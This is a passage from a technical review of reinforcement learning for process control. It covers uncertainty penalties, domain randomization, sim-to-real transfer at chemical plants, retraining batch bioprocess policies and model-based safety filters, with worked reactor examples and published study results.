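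A later study of predictive control supports using margins. *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) used Gaussian processes to control a simulated batch polymerization and refitted them after each batch. When only the average prediction had to meet the limits, the controller violated them significantly, and large violations continued in later batches even though the data by then included examples of violations. When the limits had to hold with 95% probability, none of 20 simulations violated them in the first batch. Both versions reached good economic performance after about seven batches.

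### Choosing the weight

The penalty weight prescribed by theory requires an uncertainty estimate that nobody has, so engineers must choose the weight by experiment, and the outcome can be sensitive to their choice. In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) trained walking policies for a four-legged robot in a learned model and penalized disagreement among five networks. A weight of 1 worked well. With a weight of 0.5 or less, the policies earned high rewards in the model but collided or fell when tested on the true dynamics. With a weight of 2 or more, the robot stood still or made small, useless movements.

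Li and colleagues could identify the right penalty weight because they were able to test each policy outside the model. Doing this on a plant would mean also running the policies that exploit the model. The method did work on a real robot, using only about an hour of recorded walking as data. The recordings, like many plant records, contained no failures, and the penalty helped by keeping the policy close to the recorded behaviour.

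Better uncertainty estimates would make the penalty weight easier to choose. According to *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026), inaccurate estimates often make penalized policies perform worse. Its method therefore treats the model itself as uncertain during training instead of attaching a separate penalty to each prediction. Upadhyay's *UNIQ* (2026) calibrates a value function's uncertainty on held-out data and uses it to vary the caution from state to state, with mixed results on standard tasks. In the critic penalty of Chan and colleagues, the uncertainty has the same units as the return, so its weight is easier to interpret than one that must convert an unrelated error measure into those units.

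However, calibrating a model's uncertainty on held-out records has the same weakness as testing the model on them, because training moves the policy into conditions unlike those in the records. The reflux surrogate fits its records perfectly, so its calibrated uncertainty would be zero.

### What caution costs

A penalty can also keep a policy away from better conditions that the plant has never tried. Return to the reactor that operators hold at 396 K, and to the surrogate that extends its profit line of 100 euros per hour per kelvin past the 400 K limit. Suppose the surrogate's uncertainty about profit is $20d^2$ euros per hour at $d$ kelvin above 396 K. The policy then maximizes

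$$100\,d - 20\,\lambda\,d^2$$

and settles at $d = 2.5/\lambda$. With a weight of 0.5, it runs the reactor at 401 K and degrades the product. With a weight of 1, it stops at 398.5 K and gives up 150 of the 400 euros per hour available. With a weight of 2, it gives up 275. The ideal weight is 0.625, but calculating it requires knowing where degradation begins.

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) illustrate the same drawback with a game of 100 rounds and two options. The first option gives a reward half the time, and the records contain no trials of the second. The ensemble's predictions differ about ten times as much for the second option, so a policy trained with a large enough penalty never tries it, however good it is. The researchers instead trained a policy with memory on many plausible models. It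 tried the second option briefly and then kept to the better one. This lost a little reward when the second option was worse and gained much more when it was better.

The full algorithm, NEUBAY, subtracts no penalty but stops a rollout when the ensemble's disagreement becomes too large. Its rollouts often run for 64 to 512 steps, which reduces the policy's dependence on the critic. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and equal rewards at every step, the critic supplies about 8% of the estimated return after 256 simulated steps, compared with 95% after five. Across 33 datasets, NEUBAY roughly matched the leading cautious methods, and it beat the previous best results on seven. It did best where the recorded behaviour was poor, or mediocre but moderately varied.

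A policy of this kind learns about the plant by experimenting on it. In the game, a bad experiment means losing one round, but in an exothermic reactor it could cause a thermal runaway. The approach is therefore better suited to decisions whose worst outcome is a poor batch.

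## How far do domain randomization and later adaptation close the gap to the plant?

An engineer with a process simulator does not have to keep the policy close to recorded conditions, because a simulator can produce conditions that the plant has never recorded. Domain randomization, which robotics researchers proposed in 2017, trains one policy on many versions of a simulator with different parameter values. At the start of each episode, the program draws a set of parameters $\xi$ from a distribution $\rho$ and keeps it fixed until the episode ends. Training then solves

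$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\rho}\big[J(\pi;\xi)\big]$$

where $J(\pi;\xi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ in version $\xi$. The citrate policy of Zheng and colleagues maximized the same kind of average, but with a distribution inferred from batches. In domain randomization, engineers often choose the ranges by judgement.

### Many versions of one reactor

Suppose a policy for the cooled reactor trains in a single simulator with a clean coil. With a target of 0.85 moles of A per litre, the best steady operation is at the 327 K limit. In this simulator, coolant at 301.3 K holds the vessel there. The policy can learn that one setting and make little use of the measured temperature. On a coil that transfers 2% less heat, the same setting would leave the vessel at 328.3 K.

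If the heat-transfer coefficient $UA$ varies between episodes by up to 10% either way, no fixed coolant temperature keeps the vessel within its limits in every episode. At the lowest $UA$, the coolant must be no warmer than about 298.5 K to keep the vessel below 327 K. At the highest, it must be at least 299.8 K to keep the vessel above the lower limit of 321 K. A policy can therefore earn a high average return only if it responds to the measured temperature. A policy that remembers earlier measurements can also infer from the vessel's response how well the coil transfers heat.

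### Average or worst case

A policy can have a high average reward across the simulated reactors and still fail in a few of them. Suppose 5% of the reactors have a badly fouled coil. A hot-running policy scores 100 in the other reactors and −200 in the fouled ones, while a cooler policy scores 80 in all of them. The hot policy averages 85, so training selects it even though it fails whenever the coil is fouled. If the engineer had assumed 10% fouled coils, the hot policy would average only 70 and training would select the cooler one.

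Worst-case training instead solves

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\xi\in\Xi}\; J(\pi;\xi)$$

where $\Xi$ is the set of permitted parameter values. It selects the cooler policy however rare fouling is. But the harshest version in the set then determines the result, even if no real plant would ever behave that way. A compromise is to maximize the average over the worst 20% of episodes, a measure known as conditional value-at-risk. In the example with 5% fouled coils, it is 25 for the hot policy and 80 for the cooler one.

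In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Scheduling of Chemical Production Processes*, Mowbray, Zhang and Del Rio Chanona (2022) compared training on the average outcome with training on the worst 20% of outcomes. Their simulated plant had to process eight customer orders on four units, with random processing times and due dates. The score penalized total production time and lateness. Across six settings, training on the worst 20% improved the score in four and worsened it in two.

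With every source of uncertainty included, the average of the worst 20% improved from −101.1 to −96.7. The overall average also improved, from −75.3 to −73.2, even though the first policy had been trained to maximize it. The random search used for training had evidently not found the best policy for the average, so part of the improvement may be luck.

### Too narrow and too wide

In the earlier reactor example, profit rises by 100 euros per hour for each kelvin up to 400 K, and the simulator predicts temperatures 3 K too low. Here, the policy sets the heat input and has no measurement that reveals the error. The engineer shifts the simulated temperature by up to $w$ kelvin either way and requires every shifted version to stay at or below 400 K. Training then settles on a heat input that brings the real vessel to $403-w$ kelvin.

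With $w=1$, the vessel runs at 402 K and degrades the product, so part of the false gain remains. With $w=3$, it runs at exactly 400 K. With $w=10$, it runs at 393 K, 3 K below the temperature the operators already use, and the new policy earns 300 euros per hour less than they do. Choosing the ideal range requires knowing the size of the error.

In the scheduling study, Mowbray and colleagues also tested what happens when the assumed range is wrong. They ran the policy trained for the average, without retraining, in plants where the limits on processing times differed from those in training by one or two time intervals. They also varied the error in the due dates, which is why the table gives ranges. Each result comes from 500 simulations.

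| Error in processing-time limits | Average score | Average of worst 20% | Estimated probability of meeting constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| none, as trained | −75.3 | −101.1 | 0.99 |
| one interval | −76.0 to −78.0 | −104.4 to −106.8 | 0.95 |
| two intervals | −81.5 to −83.9 | −116.2 to −121.7 | 0.78 to 0.82 |

Wrong due dates alone had almost no effect. An error of one interval in the processing times lowered the average score by less than 4%. An error of two intervals lowered it by 8 to 11%, and about one schedule in five then broke a constraint that training had enforced only through a penalty. Built-in logic blocked most other forbidden choices, such as starting a new order in a busy unit, whether or not the policy had trained with the right processing times. The researchers did not repeat the test with a policy trained on the worst 20%, so it is unknown whether that objective would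 have helped against wrong assumptions.

Randomizing parameters over a wide range can make a policy less accurate on the nominal model. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara, 2026), a hardware study from outside the process industries, varied six physical parameters of a simulated vehicle powertrain by 50% either way. On the nominal model, a policy trained this way had a tracking error of 0.98, compared with 0.59 for a conventional controller designed for that model. At the extremes of the range, the policy's average error was 1.48 and the conventional controller's was 1.67.

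Adding a limited learned correction to the conventional controller reduced the error at the extremes to 1.09, still above the 0.80 on the nominal model. This combination worked on a physical test bench without further tuning. The bench result therefore supports combining randomization with a model-based controller, but it doesn't show that randomization alone is enough.

### Errors that every version shares

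As with an ensemble, adding more versions of the simulator cannot remove a false gain that they all share. Suppose the simulator treats a mixture as ideal, but the real mixture has an azeotrope at 91.4% purity, as in the earlier example. The engineer varies the ratio of the two components' vapour pressures between 1.1 and 1.3. In an ideal mixture, this ratio alone determines how easily the components separate, and it is above 1 in every version. Every simulated column can therefore reach 95% purity if it is tall enough, but the real column cannot get past the azeotrope.

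Varying another parameter can imitate some of the effects of a reaction missing from the simulator. At 325.3 K, a 10% loss of $UA$ from fouled coils reduces the cooling of the running reactor by about 5.2 K per minute if the coolant stays at its usual setting. A side reaction that releases the same amount of extra heat would have the same effect on the temperature, so a policy trained on fouled coils would be somewhat prepared for it. But as the vessel warms, the side reaction's heat would grow faster than the lost cooling. At 335.3 K, the lost cooling is 7.3 K per minute, while the side reaction's heat would reach about 11.6 K per minute if the side reaction had the main reaction's activation energy and the concentrations stayed the same. The policy would therefore be least prepared in the conditions that lead to a runaway. Varying $UA$ also doesn't prepare the policy for the by-product,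 which no simulated reactor contains.

Engineers can also vary the equations, for example by including a second reaction in half the simulators or by switching between several property models, but this covers only errors someone has thought of.

### A methanol column under artificial rain

The best evidence from real process equipment comes from Kubosawa, Onishi and Tsuruoka (2022). *Sim-to-real transfer in reinforcement learning-based, non-steady-state control for chemical plants* proposes a framework for changes of operation, such as a new production rate, where simulator and plant behave differently. They tested it on a real methanol-water separation column that Mitsui Chemicals uses to train its operators. Their model was a commercial simulator built for the same training.

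*Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation*, by the same researchers, describes how the framework divides the work among three learned policies. An estimator adjusts the simulator until it reproduces the plant's current temperatures, mainly by changing how much heat the column loses to the air. A planner then uses the adjusted simulator to work out how to reach the operator's target. During operation, a corrector changes the planned settings to bring the real column back towards the predicted course.

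In one test, the researchers changed the product purity while spraying the column with water to imitate heavy rain, and with the corrections the operation went as planned. *産総研とNECの連携ラボにおける取り組み* (Morinaga, 2022), a set of slides from the electronics company NEC, reports another test on the column, in which production fell from 106% to 80% of its normal rate. The change took about 40% less time with the system's guidance than when operators chose the moves themselves.

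The slides do not state how many runs were made. The tests also do not isolate the effect of randomization, because the estimator and the corrector were dealing with mismatch at the same time. Mitsui Chemicals' *スマート保安の取り組みについて* (2023), a presentation on plant safety, gives the same 40% figure but describes the operation as an increase in production.

A separate experiment does show what the estimator could learn from randomized simulations alone. Its task was to infer the purity of the column's feed, which the plant does not measure continuously. The researchers varied the feed purity and the heat loss in simulation, trained three estimators, and compared their results with laboratory samples from one day on the real column:

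| Training method | Simulated days | Real days | Mean squared error on the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 200 | 0 | 3.98 |
| Reinforcement learning | 50 | 25 | 2.28 |
| Supervised learning | 200 | 0 | 299.11 |

If purity is in per cent, the reinforcement-learning estimator was typically off by about 2.0 percentage points without plant data, which is fairly good, and by about 1.5 with 25 days of it. The researchers credit reinforcement learning with extrapolating better than supervised learning. Another likely reason is that their estimator kept running the simulator alongside the plant and used the errors in its predictions, which the supervised model could not do.

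A simulator can match the plant's temperatures even if it attributes them to the wrong cause. The researchers point out that a shifted zero in the steam meter or a change in heat loss can produce the same heat balance, and the data don't show which one occurred. The difference matters once a policy acts. If the column gets hotter, its heat loss grows but the meter's offset stays the same, so the two explanations predict different temperatures.

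The group's later results are less favourable to the learned corrector. In *Nonlinear Model Predictive Control using Neural ODE Replicas of Dynamic Simulators* (2023), Kubosawa, Onishi and Tsuruoka replayed a 40-minute artificial rainstorm in the simulator, using heat losses estimated from a test on the real column. The policy eventually restored the temperatures and kept the methanol pure, but the water leaving the bottom of the column stayed out of specification for a long time. The researchers attribute the slow response to the gap between simulation and reality. But the policy was acting in a simulator, so wrong equations cannot be the cause. A more plausible cause is that the rainstorm was unlike the disturbances in the policy's training.

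In the same study, a form of MPC handled the artificial rain on the real column. By 2024, the partners were combining MPC with a simulator-trained policy. Mitsui Chemicals' *大規模ボイラープラントで AI による運転支援に成功* (2024), a joint press release, describes how the combination guided the start-up of a large production boiler in Osaka, where heating too quickly can damage the equipment. The guidance raised the pressure about as well as skilled operators did. Operators see the predicted course before acting, so they can judge whether a move is safe. The release does not separate the policy's contribution from MPC's.

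### Bringing simulated states closer to real ones

Kubosawa and colleagues' estimator corrects the simulator's parameters while the plant is running. *A novel sim2real reinforcement learning algorithm for process control* (Liang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a "state adaptor" that aligns simulated states with real ones, after which a policy is trained with proximal policy optimization. For the reactor whose simulator predicts temperatures 3 K too low, a perfect adaptor would add 3 K to every simulated temperature, and the policy would learn the correct location of the limit.

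The method needs measurements of real states, but the policy does not have to act on the plant to obtain them. Pre-training therefore adds no risk, but the alignment does not protect the plant once the policy takes over. The alignment is also limited when plant records cover a narrow range of conditions. For example, data from a reactor held at 396 K can show a 3 K offset at that temperature, but not whether the offset is still 3 K at 400 K.

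On a simulated roasting process, the method reduced the mean squared error by 1.96% on average, or about 1% in the typical deviation. A second performance measure, R, improved by 21.64%. These figures therefore do not show how much of a real plant's mismatch the adaptor would remove. The method also changed how the critic calculates returns, so the improvement cannot all be credited to the adaptor.

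### Fine-tuning on the running process

The most direct form of adaptation is to continue training on the plant. Batch plants can do this between runs, as the next section describes, but a continuous process offers no such pause. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* tests the idea on a cooled reactor. A feedback controller moves the actual valve opening $u$ towards the opening $f(y)$ chosen by the learned policy, keeping

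$$c = u - f(y)$$

at zero, where $y$ contains the reactor and jacket temperatures. Fine-tuning uses these temperatures, the valve opening and the reward:

$$r = -u^2 - 10^6\,(C_A - C_{A,\text{ref}})^2$$

where $C_A$ is the concentration of the raw material and $C_{A,\text{ref}}$ its target. A deviation of 0.001 in concentration costs as much as opening the valve fully.

The method is harder to use on a plant because fine-tuning needs this reward, which includes the concentration. The policy itself needs only temperatures because, according to the paper, concentration is difficult to measure in real time. To calculate the reward, operators would have to wait for laboratory samples or estimate the concentration with a soft sensor. If they used a soft sensor, the policy could learn to exploit the sensor's errors.

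Two features limit sudden changes during fine-tuning. The policy starts from its simulator training, so its early actions are not random. Proximal policy optimization also limits each update by comparing an action's probability under the new policy with its probability under the old one. With a typical limit of 20%, an update gains nothing from making a good action more than 1.2 times as likely as before. The limit applies to each update separately, so ten updates could still make the action about six times as likely. The limit also does not constrain temperature, and the reward contains no penalty for overheating.

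The "actual process" in the experiment was another simulation, with a reactor volume of 6.90 cubic metres instead of 7.08, a parametric error of 2.5%. The fine-tuned policy did better than one trained from scratch on the smaller reactor, and the paper concludes that fine-tuning is safe under mismatch. The comparison mainly shows the value of starting from a trained policy. It provides little evidence about safety because the mismatch was small and no real equipment was at risk.

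ENEOS Materials took a more cautious route in a commercial deployment, using a learned controller on a column that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by the controller's supplier, Yokogawa, describes the deployment. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that operators entered the controller's proposed settings by hand before it took over the valves. Yokogawa later revised the controller using data from its operation, and the new version started in April 2022, after a scheduled maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa describes the new version as more stable and says it ran two valves efficiently for the following year.

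## How well do batch bioprocess policies transfer from kinetic models to real plants?

Controllers are easier to retrain on batch plants because each run ends before the next begins. In a fed-batch fermentation, operators feed the cells for several days and then harvest the product. Each batch is one episode, and the value of the harvest is the episode's return. This is partly why so many studies of reinforcement learning for process control use fermentations.

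Fermentations are also hard to model. Himmel and colleagues point out that the linear approximations used for steady plants are often inadequate for a batch, because it passes through a wide range of conditions, and that some data arrive only after the batch ends. Living cells respond to even mild changes in their surroundings, so two batches with the same recipe can differ. Data are scarce too, since a vessel with ten-day batches completes at most 36 a year. According to *A reinforcement learning‐based hybrid modeling framework for bioprocess kinetics identification*, the data from most fermentation studies are concentrations of biomass, nutrient and product. Engineers have to estimate every rate in the model from these few curves.

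### A kinetic model and its weak points

A kinetic model describes how fast cells grow, consume nutrients and make product. Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020), in *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization*, model a cyanobacterium that makes phycocyanin, a natural colorant. With $X$ for biomass, $N$ for nitrate and $P$ for product, the equations are

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = \mu X, \qquad \mu = \mu_{\max}\,\frac{I}{I+k_s+I^2/k_i}\,\frac{N}{N+K_N}$$

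$$\frac{dN}{dt} = F - Y\mu X, \qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = \frac{k_m I}{I+k_{sq}+I^2/k_{iq}}\,X - \frac{k_d P}{N+K_{NP}}$$

The policy sets the light intensity $I$ and the nitrate feed $F$. More light speeds up growth up to a point, then inhibits it. More nitrate also speeds up growth, but with diminishing effect. $K_N$ is the nitrate concentration that gives half the maximum growth rate. Each gram of new biomass takes up $Y$ milligrams of nitrate. The reward is the final amount of product, less a small penalty for changing the controls. Nitrate must stay below 800 mg per litre, and the product must not exceed 11 mg per gram of biomass.

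Some parameter errors hardly matter. *Reinforcement Learning for Batch Bioprocess Optimization*, an earlier study by the same group (Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues, 2019), uses constants for which growth is fastest at a light intensity of 283 micromoles per square metre per second. If the model overestimates $k_i$ by 10%, the apparent optimum moves to 297, but the real growth rate there is less than 0.1% below its maximum.

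Errors in the response to nitrate are more dangerous. Suppose all the recorded batches ran at 100 to 200 mg of nitrate per litre. The published constants are $\mu_{\max} = 0.0572$ per hour and $K_N = 393$ mg per litre. A wrong pair, 0.079 and 600, gives growth rates within 3% of the correct ones over that range, and data from a few noisy batches would not be enough to distinguish the two pairs. But at 800 mg per litre, the wrong pair overestimates growth by 18%, which exaggerates the benefit of heavy feeding.

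Suppose a culture starts at 1 gram of biomass per litre, with nitrate near 800 mg per litre and the best light for growth. After 60 hours it contains about 2.8 grams of biomass per litre, but the wrong model predicts 3.3. The extra biomass in the prediction would have taken up about 270 mg of nitrate per litre, so a feeding schedule that just meets the nitrate limit in the model far exceeds it in the vessel. A policy that measures nitrate can cut the feed only at its next decision, and decisions are 20 hours apart in the version of this process that Pan and colleagues use.

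An error in the product rate $k_m$ directly affects the other limit, because the predicted product is proportional to $k_m$ for a given schedule of light and feed. If the model's value is 5% too low, a schedule that reaches 11 mg per gram in the model reaches about 11.6 mg per gram on the plant.

### Retraining the last layers between batches

The 2019 study is the best-known attempt to correct such errors from batch to batch. Its policy is a recurrent neural network, which receives recent states and actions as well as the current state. The network outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution, and the controller draws its next action from that distribution. Training uses the REINFORCE algorithm, which runs $K$ batches and then updates the network's weights $\theta$:

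$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_k-\bar J\big)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_t \log \pi_\theta\big(u_t^k\mid x_t^k\big)$$

Here $J_k$ is the return of batch $k$, $\bar J$ is the average return and $\alpha$ is the step size. The update makes actions from better-than-average batches more likely. It contains no process equations, so it works the same way on a simulator and a plant.

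Petsagkourakis and colleagues first train the policy on a simplified model, where running a batch takes almost no resources, then freeze the early layers of the network and retrain only the last hidden layers on the "true" process. Retraining every layer could trap the policy in a poor solution or make it diverge, because the plant supplies so little data. Even one layer of 20 neurons with 20 inputs has 420 adjustable parameters, while each update on the plant uses only 25 returns. An earlier conference version, *Reinforcement Learning for Batch-to-Batch Bioprocess Optimisation*, also updated the policy between batches, and the researchers report that freezing layers made adaptation much faster.

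The researchers tested the method on three simulated plants. In the first test, the plant's equations differed from the training model's. The model added reactant at the full feed rate, whereas the plant added it at less than half that rate, and hardly at all while there was little product. The plant also had random disturbances.

After 80,000 simulated batches, the policy's return in the model was 0.64, the same as conventional optimization achieved. After four updates on the plant, each using 25 batches, its return there was 0.591. The best possible return on the plant without disturbances was 0.583, and the researchers attribute the policy's slightly higher return to the disturbances. About 8% of the return predicted by the model was therefore unattainable on the plant, even with retraining.

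The second test started from the same pretrained policy but used a plant with a different kind of randomness, and the policy adapted faster. The third used the phycocyanin process, which has an abrupt switch because product forms only when nitrate is at or below 500 mg per litre and biomass is at least 10 g per litre. This test was the most realistic of the three, but the training model had no error in its kinetics. It used the same equations as the plant and lacked only the disturbances and measurement noise.

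In all three tests the policy did better than NMPC, which recalculated the rest of the batch at every step. The policy was already ahead before its first update on the plant, so the comparison does not show how much retraining helped. The researchers attribute the policy's advantage to reinforcement learning taking future uncertainty into account. That can only be part of the explanation in the first test, because the policy had trained on a model without disturbances, where the only randomness came from its own actions. The policy also took 0.002 seconds per decision, compared with two to four minutes for NMPC in the third test, but this hardly matters when decisions are hours apart.

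Each test used 100 batches on the plant. At ten days per batch, as in Pan and colleagues' version, that would occupy one vessel for 1,000 days. The researchers note that fewer batches would have been enough to beat NMPC. Every learning batch also includes randomly drawn actions, and the method had no reliable way to keep the process within limits. The researchers left that problem to future work.

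### Margins from simulated batches

Their 2020 methods address the limits with the same kind of penalty that Mowbray and colleagues later used in the lutein study, which lowers the reward whenever the state comes within a constraint margin of a limit. Simulated batches determine the size of the margins. The procedure starts by training a policy without margins and simulating many batches with it. For limit $j$ at time $t$, the margin is then

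$$b_{j,t} = \gamma_j\,\big[\,q_{1-\delta}(g_{j,t}) - \bar g_{j,t}\,\big]$$

where $g_{j,t}$ is the amount by which the state exceeds the limit, $\bar g_{j,t}$ its average over the simulated batches and $q_{1-\delta}$ the value that a share $1-\delta$ of them stay below. For example, if nitrate averages 95% of its limit at some point and 99% of batches stay below 98%, the starting margin is 3% of the limit. The program retrains the policy with these margins, simulates new batches, counts how many stay within all limits throughout, and adjusts the multipliers $\gamma_j$ until the share is high enough.

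*Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty* (Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues, 2020) uses a single multiplier, found by bisection, to scale all the margins. The later chance-constrained method gives each limit its own multiplier and chooses the multipliers by Bayesian optimization. Pan and colleagues apply margins to Q-learning. For each limit, they train a network to predict the worst violation still to come after a given action. The controller picks the action with the highest estimated return among those whose predicted violation, plus the margin, is at most zero.

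The table shows the results for the chance-constrained policy gradient and for Q-learning, all of them from simulations.

| Method and test | Required share of batches within all limits | Share without margins | Share with margins | Product lost to margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, kinetic equations | 99% | 51% | 100% | 2% |
| Policy gradient, Gaussian process | 95% | 24% | 97% | 11% |
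| Q-learning, kinetic equations | 99% | 18% | 99% | 2% |
| Q-learning, semi-batch chemical reactor | 90% | 56% | 91% | 22% |

The single-multiplier method lost about 8% of the product, ending at a concentration of 0.159 instead of 0.172. Its product equation was slightly different, so the single multiplier may not explain all of the larger loss. In the chemical reactor, the main obstacle was the temperature limit of 420 K, and staying below it reduced performance considerably.

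Pan and colleagues also tested nonlinear model predictive control, which broke a limit in 53% of the phycocyanin batches and 66% of the chemical ones. But this controller used average parameter values and no margins, so the results are stronger evidence for the value of margins than for the value of learning.

The policy-gradient method also guards against lucky simulations by comparing the requirement with a lower confidence bound on the share of good batches, rather than with the share itself. For 99% reliability at 99% confidence, no more than two of 1,000 simulated batches may break a limit. However, the published stopping rule tolerates a squared difference of 0.0001 between the bound and the requirement, so it would accept a lower bound of 98%. Trying up to 13 policies weakens the protection further. If all of them were slightly too risky, the chance that at least one would pass a 99%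 confidence test could be as high as 12%.

A more serious limitation is that the margins, like domain randomization, cover only the errors that the engineer simulates. In the tests with kinetic equations, only the starting concentrations and three constants, $k_s$, $k_i$ and $K_N$, vary from batch to batch. Everything else, including the form of the equations, is exact. All three studies describe the variation in the constants as 10%, but Pan and colleagues define this as a variance equal to 10% of the mean, so the standard deviations are only 1.5 to 2.4% of the mean. The policy-gradient studies use the same numbers and appear to follow the same convention.

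The product rate $k_m$ is one of the constants that do not vary. The margins in the phycocyanin test reduced the product by only about 2%, so they would probably be too small to cover the 5% error in $k_m$ described earlier. The stated 99% reliability would then apply only to the simulator, and the plant could break the quality limit in most batches.

The Gaussian-process test depends less on the kinetic model, because its training model was fitted to eight batches without using the kinetic equations. The larger loss of product reflects the training model's greater uncertainty. But those eight batches came from the same simulated process, with settings spread evenly over the permitted range.

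### A simulated penicillin plant

*Implementation and assessment of Advanced Reinforcement Learning methods for control*, Simethy's master's thesis prepared with the engineering company ABB, uses a much more detailed model called IndPenSim. It simulates penicillin production in a 100,000-litre vessel, and its developers checked it against records of ten industrial batches. A fixed recipe runs the process for the first 70 hours, then the policy takes over for 160 hours. The policy receives nine measurements and sets the flows of sugar, oil, water and air, the vessel pressure, and the target for phenylacetic acid, an ingredient of penicillin.

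The best policy used an algorithm called robust predictable control, which limits how much information the policy can take from its measurements and favours states whose next step is easy to predict. The thesis compares its yield with results that other researchers obtained on the same simulator:

| Controller | Average yield (kg) | Spread (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | 2,882 | ± 745 |
| Fixed recipe | 2,912 | ± 786 |
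| Feedback control of phenylacetic acid | 3,517 | ± 315 |
| Soft actor-critic, earlier study | 3,944 | ± 272 |
| NMPC | 3,987 | ± 265 |
| Robust predictable control | 4,921 | ± 337 |

Going by the averages, the new policy did 69% better than the fixed recipe, although the thesis gives the improvement as 57%. It also beat NMPC by 23%, even though NMPC had access to all 35 of the simulator's outputs. The policy may have found a better way to run the process, the earlier study may have set tighter limits, or the policy may be exploiting an error in the simulator. The thesis offers no evidence of such an error but does not rule it out. The simulator's agreement with ten industrial batches is weak evidence that it is accurate when the process is run in a way that raises the yield so much.

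Simethy also tested the policy under conditions that were not in its training. When the policy acted hourly, changing the vessel or stirrer radius by 10% reduced the yield by at most 7%. With several faults at once, such as wrong air and coolant flows, the yield stayed above the 2,000 kg target. These tests checked the policy's response to equipment changes, but the equations for growth and penicillin formation stayed the same.

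A simulator's software can substantially change its results, as one accidental finding shows. A Python translation of IndPenSim had the same equations and constants as the MATLAB original and, according to the thesis, differed only in its numerical solver. The two versions agreed closely after one hour, but after 120 hours the original had produced 1,808 kg of penicillin, 27% more than the translation's 1,421 kg. The translation then became unstable, so Simethy trained on the original. Smaller kinetic models also need a carefully chosen solver. *Circular Microalgae-Based Carbon Control for Net Zero* (2025), for example, trains policies for lighting microalgae on a model solved with the error-prone Euler method.

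The policies in *Circular Microalgae-Based Carbon Control for Net Zero* ran only in simulation, and other recent work focuses on making better use of models and the few batches available. *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Dynamic Metabolic Control* (Espinel‐Ríos, Walser and Zhang, 2025) trains a policy to adjust enzyme production inside cells, using a surrogate model and domain randomization. *Iterative Learning Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2026) combines reinforcement learning with iterative learning control, an older technique that uses the errors of one batch to correct the next. *Meta-learning for sample-efficient Bayesian optimisation of fed-batch processes* (2026) learns how reaction parameters vary between batches and optimizes the feed, starting conditions and stopping time of a simulated penicillin reactor in a few experiments, without training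 a policy.

### Tests on living cells

A few learned controllers have run on real cultures. In *In Vivo Learning-Based Control of Microbial Populations Density in Bioreactors*, Brancato, Salzano and colleagues (2024) calibrated a simple model with a single experiment and used the model to generate training data. They then ran the policy on live bacteria in a Chi.Bio, a low-cost laboratory bioreactor. The policy controlled the density of the culture about as well as a conventional feedback controller and model predictive control (MPC).

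This is a real transfer from a model to living cells, and it took very little data. But a controller has less room to exploit model errors when it holds density at a target than when it maximizes a harvest. Model errors can't make tracking look better than perfect, but an error in a growth rate can inflate the predicted harvest by any amount. Feedback can also correct the density during the run, while mistakes in a feeding policy may not become apparent until the harvest.

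Controlling a mixture of species is harder because one can outgrow another. *Deep reinforcement learning for the control of microbial co-cultures in bioreactors* describes a controller for two strains of *E. coli* in a simulated continuous bioreactor. *Enhancing reinforcement learning for population setpoint tracking in co-cultures* (2024), also a simulation study, recommends training on approximate models and randomizing them before using a policy on a real culture. Brancato, Salzano and colleagues (2025) have since applied their approach to a living culture of two species in *A bioreactor-based architecture for in vivo model-based and sim-to-real learning control*.

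The main industrial-scale example is the photobioreactor deployment mentioned in the first section, which Gil, Del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement learning meets bioprocess control through behaviour cloning*. The journal version (2025) describes it as, to the researchers' knowledge, the first industrial validation of reinforcement learning in a bioprocess. The policy was initially trained by imitation, so the deployment does not test a policy that maximized its return in a kinetic model.

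No published study appears to have trained a batch feeding policy to maximize the harvest in a kinetic model and then run it in a real fermenter. In 2020, Petsagkourakis and colleagues named experimental verification as their next step, but the "plants" in their chance-constrained study and in Pan and colleagues' work were still simulations.

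## Can a predictive safety filter catch exploitation if it relies on a model too?

The remedies so far mostly change how engineers train a policy. A predictive safety filter instead checks each action before it reaches the plant. If a model predicts that the action would break a limit, the filter replaces it with the nearest action that would not. The filter therefore stops only exploits that break a limit. It would not change the actions of a policy that earns false profit from inconsistent enthalpies while keeping every temperature in range.

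### The filter's optimization problem

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, describe a filter that solves the following problem at every step:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \|u_L - u_0\|$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad x_0 = x(k),\quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i,u_i),\quad x_i \in \mathbb{X},\quad u_i \in \mathbb{U},\quad x_N \in \mathcal{S}$$

Here $u_L$ is the action the policy proposes, $x(k)$ is the current state and $f$ is the model. The sets $\mathbb{X}$ and $\mathbb{U}$ contain the permitted states and actions. The calculation is the same as in MPC except that its objective is to stay close to the proposed action. The filter applies $u_0$ and stores the rest of the plan as a backup.

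The plan must end in $\mathcal{S}$, a region where a known controller can keep the plant within its limits indefinitely. Otherwise, a plan could respect the limits for $N$ steps and end just before an unavoidable runaway. An engineer might choose $\mathcal{S}$ to be the region around a steady state that a conventional controller has held for years. *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning* uses a similar set for a cooled reactor. That set covers the whole temperature range but only part of the concentration range. Computing such a set usually requires a model too.

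### One step on the cooled reactor

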